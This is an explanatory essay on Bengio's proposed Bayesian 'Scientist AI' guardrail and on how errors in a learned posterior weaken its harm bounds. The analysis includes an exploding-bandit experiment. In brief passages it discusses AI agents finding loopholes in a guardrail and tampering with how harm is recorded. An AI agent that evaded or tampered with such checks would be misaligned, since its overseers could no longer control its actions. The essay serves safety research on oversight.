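# Whether Learned Bayesian Posteriors Are Reliable Enough for AI Safety Guardrails

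## The proposed guardrail and the learned posterior behind it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts on its own, for example by running code, editing files, sending messages or spending money. A guardrail checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. AI companies mostly use either a small classifier trained on examples of harm or a second large language model as the guardrail. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed one that would instead estimate the probability of harm in the Bayesian way, by weighing many possible explanations of the world against the data. Nobody can carry out that calculation exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the guardrail's usefulness would depend on how good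 the approximation is.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest early statement of the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that training an AI to imitate people and then rewarding it for results gives it goals that no one chose, including self-preservation. As an alternative, they describe a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. They expect it to speed up scientific research and help build more capable AI safely, and they want to use it to double-check the actions of agents built by others. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

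### The design in outline

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents the current version of the design. Its central component is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement in ordinary language, with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output might be 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but they are for which word somebody would write next.

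The designers change the training data so that the network can learn to infer what is true from what people write. Under what they call contextualization, most sources enter the dataset as records that a certain person made a certain claim at a certain time. A separate "factual" syntax covers measurements, the outputs of executed programs, proved theorems, and hypotheses whose truth the network has to infer. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that if the internet filled up with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, the pages would improve the model's picture of the people who write them without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape. A further requirement, consequence invariance, is that the training signal may depend only on how well the network accounts for a fixed dataset, and never on what happens after someone reads its answers.

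The guardrail is ordinary code wrapped around the Predictor. In LawZero's worked example, a user submits the statement that a certain procedure will yield five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives it a probability of 55%. Before releasing that number, the code queries the Predictor for the probability that releasing it will lead to harm, and gets 30%. It compares this with the probability of the same harm if it releases nothing, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. Bengio and Richardson's team measure the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the chance of harm without release were 1%, the log-odds would rise from about −4.6 to −0.85, which means the odds of harm would be some 42 times higher. The threshold is a choice about acceptable risk, which Bengio leaves to society. For an agent, the procedure is the same, with a proposed action in place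 of an answer.

### Theories, priors and posteriors

The Predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior, illustrated here with an invented example. An agent managing a company's servers proposes to restart one while a backup is running. The logs show five earlier restarts, all without data loss and none during a backup. There are three candidate theories. A theory, written τ, is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the world produces observations.

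| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of the five clean restarts | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of data loss now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: restarts never lose data | 0.60 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B: every restart has a 20% chance of losing data | 0.30 | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 | 0.098 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| C: a restart loses data exactly when a backup is running | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.13 | 1 |

The prior is the probability of a theory before the data, and the likelihood is the probability that the theory gave to the data that in fact arrived. The posterior is proportional to their product. To turn the products into probabilities one divides by their sum, here 0.798:

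P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′)

Weighting each theory's chance of data loss by its posterior gives 0.12 × 0.2 + 0.13 × 1, or about 15%.

The five clean restarts cut the probability of theory B from 0.30 to 0.12. A is still six times as probable as C, as in the prior, because the restarts had probability 1 under both. Most of the 15% therefore comes from the prior. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes a more cautious guardrail that rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm from it, as C does here. The reasoning is that the true theory, τ*, ought to be among the plausible ones, so if it predicts harm, the check will find a theory that does. Bengio and others have since turned this reasoning into bounds on the probability of harm that hold under certain conditions.

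### Why a network has to stand in for the calculation

In practice, there are far more than three theories to consider. Bengio suggests representing theories as computer programs and giving shorter programs a higher prior, in proportion to 2 to the power of minus L for a program of L bits. Twelve characters of text take up roughly 100 bits, and there are about 10³⁰ strings of that length. The sum in the denominator includes all of them and everything longer. The set of theories that fit the data tends to shrink exponentially as data accumulate, but the remaining theories still have to be found. A guardrail must repeat a sum of this kind for every action it checks.

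Statisticians have long had ways of sampling from a posterior without computing the sum. The standard one, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from theory to theory, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. It is slow and must be rerun for each new question one conditions on. Amortized inference instead trains a network once, on a great many cases, to output an approximate posterior, written q, for any new query in one or a few passes. Bengio prefers this approach because a larger network or a longer training run improves the approximation without new data, and because a network can exploit regularities to generalize over theories that nobody has scored. However, q is only the network's estimate, and a user cannot tell from q alone how far it is from the exact posterior.

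Bengio's group initially proposed sampling hypotheses with a type of network called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object step by step, such as a program one token at a time or a causal diagram one arrow at a time, and at each step it outputs probabilities for the next piece. Training aims to make the network produce each object with a probability proportional to a score that the designer supplies. If the score is prior times likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the posterior. In the server example, the scores are 0.600, 0.098 and 0.100, so it would produce theory C about one time in eight without anyone having to add up the scores. Several training objectives reach this proportionality at their optimum, but an actual training run may stop well short of it.

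In the 2026 design, the posterior is instead over the truth or falsity of a vast set of natural-language statements, and the Predictor directly estimates the probability that a statement is true. For harder questions, a second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, somewhat like the steps of a proof sketch. The system then averages the Predictor's answers over them. The Explainer is also an amortized sampler, so the same doubts apply to it.

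Many learned guardrails don't use a posterior. For example, *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a small recurrent network that follows an agent's actions and outputs learned risk scores in 25 milliseconds per call. In an online evaluation, it reached a 72.92% safety rate while preserving 90.38% of task utility. The method sets its thresholds from the scores of safe trajectories to control false alarms, but it does not bound the probability that an action it allows will cause harm.

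### Three gaps between the output and the truth

A Bayesian guardrail is meant to offer more than DreamGuard does, but it can fall short in three places. These need separate treatment because each has different remedies.

The approximation gap is the difference between the network's answer and the exact posterior for the same model and data. Suppose the network never proposes theory C. The weights on A and B become 0.86 and 0.14, and the estimated chance of data loss drops from 15% to about 3%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the restart based on the exact figure but allow it based on the network's estimate. Bengio calls missing theories the really serious danger. Giving weight to a theory that does not deserve it mostly makes the guardrail too cautious. More computing power narrows the approximation gap and could in principle close it.

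More computing power does not narrow the model gap, which is the difference between the exact posterior and the truth. If restarts lose data when the disk is nearly full, and none of the three theories accounts for disk space, then 15% is the correct output of the calculation but has little to do with the risk. Statisticians call this misspecification. Bengio and Richardson's team acknowledge that their posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. Their safety argument is relative to that posterior, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or compute.

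The deployment gap is the distance between the cases on which someone has tested the network and the cases it meets in use. In theory, the 2026 design includes this gap in the approximation gap, because it measures danger under the same posterior that the network is learning to match. But an engineer with one finite network and a finite set of test questions can't combine the two gaps this way. The problem is worse because the supervised agent chooses the questions the network meets in use. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio explained that an agent trained separately, with some information about what the guardrail had rejected before, might find a loophole in it. He called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" and proposed training the agent and guardrail together, so that the agent is never optimized in regions where the guardrail is unsure. That seems sensible,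 but it isn't possible for the first use he has in mind, which is adding the Predictor to agents that other companies have already trained.

How small these gaps must be depends on how people use the estimate. If it serves as a warning signal, with a person reviewing the highest-scoring actions, the ranking matters much more than the values. In the server example, an estimate of 3% instead of 15% may be harmless, because thousands of routine actions would still score far below 3%. If the estimate drives a filter that blocks actions automatically, errors near the threshold matter, and so does the miss rate on the kinds of actions the agent actually proposes. Testers can measure that rate, as Lin and colleagues did for DreamGuard, as long as the test cases resemble the real ones. A guarantee is much harder to support because it covers every action that might come up, including ones no tester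 thought of, and a single plausible theory missing from q can make it false. Evidence good enough for a warning signal may therefore provide almost no support for a guarantee.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero launched with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it far more, reported as 300 million Canadian dollars, although LawZero (2026) wrote "up to" that amount. The money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to Riehl (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

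The published work is still mainly theory: the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview from March 2026, and the July 2026 paper, which includes a theorem bounding the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor. The July paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for that paper, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team proposes experiments to test them. The only experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 finds that existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activations. That finding does not bear on whether a Predictor's probabilities are any good.

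The page lists no measurements from a trained Predictor. LawZero may well have some, since Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. In the April interview Bengio agreed that a rough early version was "exactly the plan". He said it could be built by training small models of under about 10 billion weights from scratch, or by continuing to train a strong existing model on contextualized data. His mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so trust in a fine-tuned guardrail would have to rest entirely on tests. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

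Until then, the best evidence on learned posteriors comes from fields where researchers have trained such networks and checked them against known answers. The largest of these fields is simulation-based inference, in which scientists train a network on simulated examples to estimate a simulator's unknown parameters from real data. Its problems are far smaller than predicting whether an action will cause harm, and in many of them researchers can compute the exact posterior for comparison, which no one will be able to do for the Predictor.

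## State the harm bound and its conditions

No one can compute the exact posterior for a problem the size of the Predictor's, but it is still useful to know what a guardrail could guarantee if someone could. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) assumes a hypothetical "oracle" that returns the correct posterior over theories. The paper uses this oracle to prove upper bounds on the probability of harm under the true theory, without needing to know which theory that is.

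### A committee of theories

In the server example, theory A (restarts are safe) has a posterior probability of 75%, C (restarts lose data during a backup) has 13%, and B (every restart carries a 20% risk) has 12%. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm, weighted by these probabilities, gives a posterior predictive probability of 15%. This is a sensible number to bet on, but at most one theory is true, and if that theory is C, the restart will certainly lose data.

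A cautious guardrail would block an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicted harm. It is difficult to decide which theories are plausible enough to include. Including too few may leave out the true theory, while including too many would block every action because some implausible theory would always predict harm.

The quantity to bound is P(H | x, τ*, D), the probability of harm H according to the true theory τ*. The context x includes the proposed action, and D is the observations so far.

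### The bound for independent data

The simplest case is one in which every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. With probability 1, there comes a point after which the true theory has more posterior weight than any rival. Proposition 3.3 uses this fact. It defines a cautious theory, written τ̃, as the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm:

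τ̃ = the theory τ that maximizes P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D)

The proposition states that there is some number N such that, after at least N observations,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D)

The bound holds because the product for τ̃ is by definition at least as large as the product for τ*, while τ* has at least as much weight as τ̃ after N observations. τ̃ must therefore predict at least as much harm as τ*. In the server example, the products are 0 for A, 0.025 for B and 0.125 for C. The guardrail picks C and sets the bound at 100%, which is valid whichever of the three is true.

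Before N the bound can fail badly. Suppose the true theory has 5% of the weight and gives harm a probability of 100%, while a rival has 90% of the weight and gives harm a probability of 10%. Weight times harm probability is 0.05 for the true theory and 0.09 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival and reports 10% when the true probability is 100%. The proposition gives no value for N, and a user cannot tell from the data whether N has passed.

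The wait is longer when the theories' predictions are more alike. Each observation increases the logarithm of the true theory's lead over a rival by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two theories' predictions are. If the true theory puts the chance of an accident at 1% and the rival puts it at 2%, the divergence is about 0.003, and it takes around 1,500 observations for the true theory to gain a factor of 100. If two theories make identical predictions about the observations, no number of observations can distinguish them. A and C agree about every restart outside a backup, so the logs can't distinguish them if the agent never restarts a server during one. Proposition 3.3 excludes such pairs by requiring the theories to be distinct.

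### Why the true theory rarely loses most of its weight

An agent's observations are not independent draws, because its actions change what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat each theory as a distribution over whole sequences of observations. They no longer rely on the true theory having the highest posterior probability, only on that probability not falling too far.

The argument uses a quantity W, equal to one divided by the posterior weight of the true theory, so W rises as that weight falls. Each new observation multiplies the weight by the probability the true theory gave that observation, divided by the committee's average probability for it. W is therefore multiplied by the inverse of that ratio. Each observation occurs with the probability the true theory gives it, so the expected value of the inverse ratio is its sum over all possible observations, weighted by that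 probability. The weighting cancels the denominator, leaving the sum of the committee's average probabilities, which is at most 1. On average, then, W does not rise, which makes it a supermartingale.

The server example shows this cancellation. Suppose B is true. Before any restarts, B has a prior of 0.30 and W is 3.33. The agent then restarts a server with no backup running. With probability 0.8 the restart is clean, B's weight falls to 0.255, and W rises to 3.917. With probability 0.2 the restart loses data, which rules out A and C, and W falls to 1. The expected value of W after the restart is 0.8 × 3.917 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.33, the same as before.

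An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how high such a process can climb. The chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price rose twentyfold more than one time in twenty, anyone could make money by buying and waiting. In terms of weights, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

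P(τ* | D) ≥ δ P(τ*)

The probability is over the data that the true theory would generate. Five clean restarts cut B's weight to 41% of its prior value. If B is true, the inequality limits its chance of ever falling that far to 41%, and the actual chance is 33%. Bengio and colleagues construct a case that comes arbitrarily close to the bound, so no one can tighten the bound without further assumptions.

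### Two bounds for dependent data

Proposition 4.3, which the paper calls the weak harm bound, follows almost immediately. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and in all contexts,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ largest value over τ of [ P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D) ] / ( δ P(τ*) )

This holds because, by the result just given, the true theory's posterior weight divided by δ P(τ*) is at least 1. Evaluating the bracket at the true theory therefore shows that the right-hand side is at least the true probability of harm.

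The bound can be uninformative because it divides by δ P(τ*), which is usually tiny, while the numerator can be as large as the weight of any theory that predicts harm. In the server example, the largest product is 0.125. If δ = 0.05 and the true theory's prior is 0.10, the denominator is 0.005 and the bound is 25. Probabilities never exceed 1, so this bound gives the guardrail no information. For the bound to fall below a 5% threshold with this denominator, every theory's product would have to be under 0.00025.

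Proposition 4.5 avoids the division by consulting only some of the theories. It ranks them by posterior weight, heaviest first, and uses a cutoff α to form the plausible set. A theory belongs to the set if

P(τ | D) ≥ α × (combined weight of τ and all theories ranked above it)

If α < δ P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and in all contexts,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ largest value of P(H | x, τ, D) among theories in the plausible set

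The true theory keeps at least δ P(τ*) of the weight, which is more than α. The combined weight on the right of the membership test is never more than 1, so the true theory passes, and the largest harm estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's. The probability that the true theory is ever missing from the set is at most δ over the whole life of the system, so a guardrail that checks a million actions does not run a separate δ risk on each.

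The bound depends on the choice of α. In the server example, C stays in the plausible set as long as α is at most 1/7. With the same data and theories, the set contains all three theories at α = 0.1, and the bound on the chance of data loss is 100%. At α = 0.2 the set contains only A, and the estimate is zero. If C, with its prior of 0.10, might be the truth and the designer wants 95% confidence, the proposition requires α to be below 0.005, so it does not guarantee the estimate of zero.

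Bengio and colleagues consider this result much stronger than the weak bound, but they add that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. A network that reproduces the bulk of the posterior well may still be wrong about which theories belong to the set, because membership depends on theories with little posterior weight.

### The conditions

The theories must be countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. Theories written as finite programs meet this condition. A continuous family, such as one with a theory for every real value of a failure rate, is not countable. Each theory in it has a prior of zero, and whether the posterior settles on the truth is much harder to determine and depends on the family.

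The true theory must be on the list with a positive prior. Bengio expected his short-program prior to include a correct hypothesis, or at least the best one that people could assemble from the theories they have already expressed. The proofs cover only the case where a correct hypothesis is included. Proposition 4.5 also requires the designer to know a lower bound on the true theory's prior in order to choose α.

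The posterior must be exact, and each theory must supply its own probability of harm. The second condition is easy to overlook in the server example, where everyone knows what data loss is, but a theory of the world does not come with a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a true theory that predicts when harm occurs and a rival that predicts when somebody records harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so no amount of data from that period favors the true one. If the recording ever fails, their predictions differ just when it matters. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the recording process as a harm in itself, so that the guardrail can try to prevent the first instance.

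### The cost of caution

A guardrail that refuses everything satisfies all of these bounds. Under a prior that favors short programs, it looks as though a guardrail would have to refuse a lot to satisfy them. Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits to write, which is far too short for a realistic theory of the world. Its prior is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 95% confidence requires α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². Consider a copy of the true theory with one exception added, that the action under review causes a disaster. If the exception takes 50 bits and nobody has tried the action before, the copy fits the data equally well and has about 10⁻¹⁵ of the true theory's weight. That is tiny, but it is still about 10¹⁶ times the cutoff, so the copy enters the plausible set. Because the copy predicts disaster with certainty, the guardrail blocks the action. When the true theory holds most of the weight, the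 cutoff removes only exceptions that take more bits to write than the theory itself.

Alignment researchers debated a closely related problem in 2021, when Michael Cohen, who later co-wrote the harm bounds, presented *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* on an online forum. It proposed a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help whenever plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. One reader imagined many wrong hypotheses, each accurate except for a false alarm about one decision. He argued that the learner would have to ask for help roughly 1/*p* times, where *p* is the prior on the correct hypothesis. For a model of a person, he thought *p* was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

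Cohen agreed that no method could do better in such a case, and said his own proven bound was worse. But he called the situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. He expected a first ordinary observation, such as the paragraph he was writing, to eliminate at least half of the hypotheses that started out ahead of the truth. As long as observations keep doing this, the cost grows only with the logarithm of the prior. Once they stop, the important quantity is the weight of the truth relative to hypotheses that behave well until a chosen moment. Another participant sketched an algorithm whose cost depends on this ratio, and the original critic replied that it might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more against the truth.

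Part of Cohen's reply also applies to the harm bound. The argument about W works from any starting time, so a designer can replace the prior with the truth's current weight. If the truth now holds at least half the weight, an α just below 0.025 gives 95% confidence from then on, and the 50-bit exception no longer applies. This would make the guardrail usable, but the theorem does not establish that the truth holds that much weight, and the oracle gives each theory's weight without identifying the true one. A designer who assumes the leading theory is probably right is again trusting the posterior, which the cautious bound was meant to avoid.

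### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem small enough that they could calculate everything. A bandit is a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. Theirs has 10 arms, each described by a list of 10 zeros and ones that the agent can see. Another list of 10 zeros and ones is hidden from the agent. An arm's average reward is the number of positions at which both lists have a one, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists. Each is a theory, and the agent starts by giving them all equal probability.

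The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, and the explosion ends the episode. The experimenters set the limit at the average reward of the best arm, which makes the most attractive arm the most dangerous one. Its reward exceeds its own average half the time. The risk falls quickly for poorer arms, as one can work out from the normal distribution:

| Average reward below the best arm's by | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance over 25 pulls |
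|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 99% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.08% |

An episode lasts at most 25 steps. At each step the agent updates its posterior and chooses an arm at random, favoring those it expects to give high rewards. Before it chooses, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of explosion is above a threshold C. If no arm is left, the episode ends.

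The experiment compared four guardrails. Two use the cautious estimates from Propositions 3.3 and 4.5. The third uses the posterior predictive probability, which is the committee's weighted average. The fourth, called the cheating guardrail in the paper, knows the hidden list and uses the true probability, so it shows what perfect knowledge would achieve. Bengio and colleagues recorded average reward and deaths for each guardrail over 10,000 episodes at several values of C.

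Even the cheating guardrail had a moderately high death rate at C = 0.1, though it had no deaths at small thresholds. As the table shows, a 10% threshold admits arms that are 2 below the best, and pulling such an arm 25 times gives a 44% chance of an explosion. A per-action threshold is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a long task. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%. The posterior predictive guardrail also had no deaths at small thresholds and performed similarly to the cheating guardrail at larger ones, so plain averaging worked quite well on this problem.

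The guardrail built on Proposition 4.5 depends heavily on α. Lowering α can only add theories to the plausible set, so the harm estimate for each arm can only rise. The guardrail then rejects more dangerous arms, but also more harmless ones, and more episodes end because no arm passes. Raising α shrinks the set toward the single most probable theory. Bengio and colleagues found that with large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of the dangerous arms. This is probably because the most dangerous arm is by construction unusually good, and a theory chosen on little evidence tends to rate it as closer to ordinary.

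This does not contradict the proposition. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, and for any α above 0.001 the proposition gives no guarantee. But it shows that a designer could choose an α that leaves the agent with something to do and end up with a "cautious" estimate that is too low on the actions the guardrail is meant to stop. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 has no formal backing here at any setting, because the agent's choices make the observations dependent and two hidden lists can occasionally amount to the same theory.

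The posteriors in this experiment were exact, because with 1,024 theories a computer can add up the denominator of Bayes' rule at every step. The true theory was always on the list, the prior matched the way the experimenters drew the hidden lists, and every theory came with a formula for the chance of an explosion. The results therefore show how the decision rules behave when the conditions for exact inference hold. They are no evidence that an amortized posterior would do as well, since the experiment didn't use a neural network.

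### The objection and the open problems

A fair objection is that the guarantee depends mostly on its conditions. The proofs take a few lines each if we assume an exact posterior, a list of theories that includes the true one, a known lower bound on that theory's prior, and a probability of harm from every theory. All the difficulty of predicting whether an AI's action will hurt someone lies in satisfying these assumptions.

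Bengio and colleagues do not really dispute this. They present the guarantee as a long-term goal, and their paper closes with open problems that match the assumptions fairly closely. Bengio explains these problems in plainer language in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. The first is whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. Another is how to estimate the posterior efficiently. He proposes amortized inference, and takes earlier work on symbolic models, such as causal diagrams, as a sign that it is feasible. A guardrail must also find the cautious theory while the agent waits. He suggests doing this with a learned sampler run at low "temperature", which concentrates it on the highest-scoring candidates.

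A complete theory of the world is too big to handle, so Bengio would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautionary stories people tell themselves before doing something risky. Such bounds might also remove the need for a single theory that gets everything right. Another problem is turning a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability. Bengio proposes that the system learn to interpret sentences as formal variables and represent ambiguity as a probability distribution over several interpretations.

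Bengio relies on more computing power to narrow the approximation gap, but Proposition 3.3 also requires the posterior to converge to the truth, which requires data. Proposition 4.5 holds without convergence only because the designer picks a small enough α.

In the July paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues argue for the 2026 design's safety only relative to the posterior, instead of meeting these conditions. The Predictor estimates a probability averaged over possibilities, so its guardrail is more like the posterior predictive one in the bandit experiment than the cautious one. (The α in that paper limits the increase in harm and is unrelated to the plausible set.) With this approach, the designer doesn't have to guess the prior weight of the true theory. However, the design loses the protection that Proposition 4.5 offers when the true theory is in the plausible set but has little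 posterior weight.

The last open problem is approximation error. Bengio asks how a guardrail can correct conservatively for the mistakes of a learned estimator, including any loopholes the agent has found. None of the three propositions contains a term for such mistakes. Ville's inequality keeps the exact posterior weight of the true theory above δ P(τ*), but it gives no lower bound on the weight a network assigns to that theory.

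## Work out how much error the bound can absorb

The proof of Proposition 4.5 is short enough to redo with the approximate posterior q to see what still holds. The derivations below extend the proof by Bengio and colleagues and do not appear in their paper.

### An error by a known factor

The proposition holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ P(τ*), so any α below that value keeps the true theory in the plausible set.

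Suppose the guardrail forms the set from q, and q never understates the true theory's weight by more than a factor of e^η:

q(τ* | D) ≥ P(τ* | D) / e^η

Then q gives the true theory at least δ P(τ*) / e^η, and the theory stays in the set if

α < δ P(τ*) / e^η

The harm bound then still holds if α is divided by e^η. In the server example, covering theory C (restarts lose data during a backup) with 95% confidence requires an α below 0.005. If the network gives C a weight of 1.25% when the exact weight is 12.5%, e^η is 10 and α must be below 0.0005. If the network never proposes C, e^η is infinite and no cutoff helps.

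Errors in the learned posterior threaten the bound only when they understate the probability of the true theory. Because nobody knows which theory is true, a designer would need to limit understatement for every theory that might be. Lowering the cutoff α also makes the guardrail refuse more. Under a prior that favors short programs, cutting α tenfold lets in theories whose exceptions are about three bits longer.

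The factor compounds if the guardrail uses each approximation q as the prior for its next update. An understatement of 1% per update grows to a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 updates. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) shows that the total error in such a scheme stays bounded as long as the error added at each step does. But one of its two sets of bounds contains a probability density that usually can't be computed. A network that recomputes the posterior from all the data at each update avoids this accumulation.

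A value for η might come from the training of a GFlowNet, the type of sampler that Bengio's group first proposed. Training compares the actual probability of each path by which the network could build an object with the probability implied by the score, and the difference on the log scale is called the residual. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) bounds the error in the log-probability of every object in terms of the largest residual over all possible paths. This is the kind of bound needed for η, and the requirement is mild, since an error of 1 in the log-probability changes α by only a factor of 2.7. However, training measures the residual only on the paths it samples. The largest residual may lie on a path that was never sampled, such as one leading to a theory the network has learned not to propose.

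### An error known only in total

A designer is more likely to know something about the total error. The usual measure is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the distance between q and the exact posterior is at most ε, then q gives the true theory at least δ P(τ*) − ε. The true theory stays in the set for any positive α up to that value, so the guarantee survives only if

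ε < δ P(τ*)

If ε is larger, q could give the true theory no weight at all and still be within the permitted distance.

The exploding bandit has 1,024 theories with equal priors. With δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.05/1,024, so the network can misplace at most about one part in 20,000 of the total weight.

Training usually reduces KL divergence, and by Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 2ε² is therefore small enough to keep total variation distance within ε. Here that is about 5 billionths of a nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). *Support-Safe Variational Hybrid Filtering for Contact-Mode and Sparse-Law Recovery* (2026) uses the same inequality to extend a bound on the probability of a wrong answer to an amortized posterior, adding the square root of half the divergence as a penalty. A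 divergence of 0.0002 nats adds one percentage point to that bound, which may be acceptable for an error rate but not when the quantity to protect is a weight of 0.00005.

Pinsker's inequality covers every possible event, so it is stricter than necessary for a single low-weight theory. A direct calculation shows that the true theory keeps at least half of its minimum weight if the divergence is no more than 7 millionths of a nat, with α reduced to match. That limit is over a thousand times looser than the one from Pinsker's inequality, but it is still very small. At 0.001 nats, measured in the direction that training usually minimizes, the network could understate the true theory's weight by a factor of two billion.

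Approximations that work well for ordinary statistics are far from this standard. In *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026) placed trained networks inside a conventional sampler. They applied it to a model of school mathematics scores with 21,757 parameters, which was simple enough to also run the sampler with exact updates. The two versions gave closely matching estimates for individual schools and countries. A classifier trained to tell their draws apart was right 50.8% of the time on the nine global parameters, roughly chance, but 76.4% of the time on all the parameters together. A classifier with accuracy *a* implies a total variation distance of at least 2*a* − 1, so the distance on the full posterior was probably above 0.5.

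### How data loosen the tolerance

The figure of 0.00005 assumes that unlucky data have pushed the true theory's weight down to a twentieth of its prior, though data usually push it up. As with α, a designer can replace the prior with the true theory's current weight. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| Case | Starting weight of the true theory | Total variation error must stay below | KL divergence that suffices (nats) |
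|---|---|---|---|
| Server example, theory C | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Bandit at the start | 1/1,024 | 0.00005 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Bandit once the truth holds half the weight | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.00125 |
| True theory that takes 100 bits to write | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻³² | 3 × 10⁻⁶³ |

From the second row to the third, the tolerance grows 512-fold and the permitted divergence about 260,000-fold. An error of 2.5% is a realistic target for a network on a problem the size of the bandit.

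The tolerance is loosest when the cautious rule is least needed. If the true theory holds half the weight, a plain weighted average is already at least half the true probability of harm. The plausible set is useful when the true theory holds a minority of the weight, and then the tolerance is tight. A designer also can't tell from q which row applies, because a network that has dropped the true theory gives the remaining theories more weight, which makes the posterior look more settled than it is.

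These conditions cover the worst case, so a guardrail that doesn't meet them may still work. For large α, the exact posterior in the bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues gave estimates at or above the true harm more often than the proposition guarantees, although the extra successes came from the less dangerous arms.

### Errors in each theory's estimate of harm

The proposition also takes each theory's own probability of harm as given. For a theory of any size, working out what it predicts for a particular action is a hard calculation in itself, and the network would approximate that too. Write h(x, τ) for the network's estimate of the harm that theory τ predicts in context x, and suppose that for the true theory it falls short by at most γ. If α also meets the condition above, then with probability at least 1 − δ

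P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ γ + largest value of h(x, τ) among theories in q's plausible set

To keep the true risk under a threshold C, the guardrail must block any action whose largest estimate exceeds C − γ. If C is 5% and γ is one percentage point, it must block every action with an estimate above 4%. If γ is five points, it must block every action with a nonzero estimate. An error bounded on the log-odds scale is easier to absorb because no finite shortfall lowers the blocking threshold to zero. For example, a shortfall of at most 1 in log-odds lowers a 5% threshold to 1.9%.

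A designer allows for error in the weights by shrinking α, which enlarges the set, and for error in the harm estimates by lowering the threshold. The guarantee requires both corrections.

### Why the plausible set is harder than the posterior

Bengio and colleagues remark, without arguing for it, that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. The server example shows one reason. With α at 0.14, the plausible set contains A, with 75% of the weight, and C, with 13%. C predicts that data loss is certain, so the estimate of harm is 100%. If the network moves one percentage point of weight from C to A, C drops out of the set, leaving only A, and the estimate falls to zero. The weighted average over all three theories falls only from 15% to 14%.

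If the same probabilities are averaged with two different sets of weights, the results differ by at most the total variation distance between the weights. *DRAFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe behavior by agents, proves a version of this for a risk score averaged over hidden risk factors. A maximum over a set of theories has no such limit, because it can depend entirely on one theory at the edge of the set.

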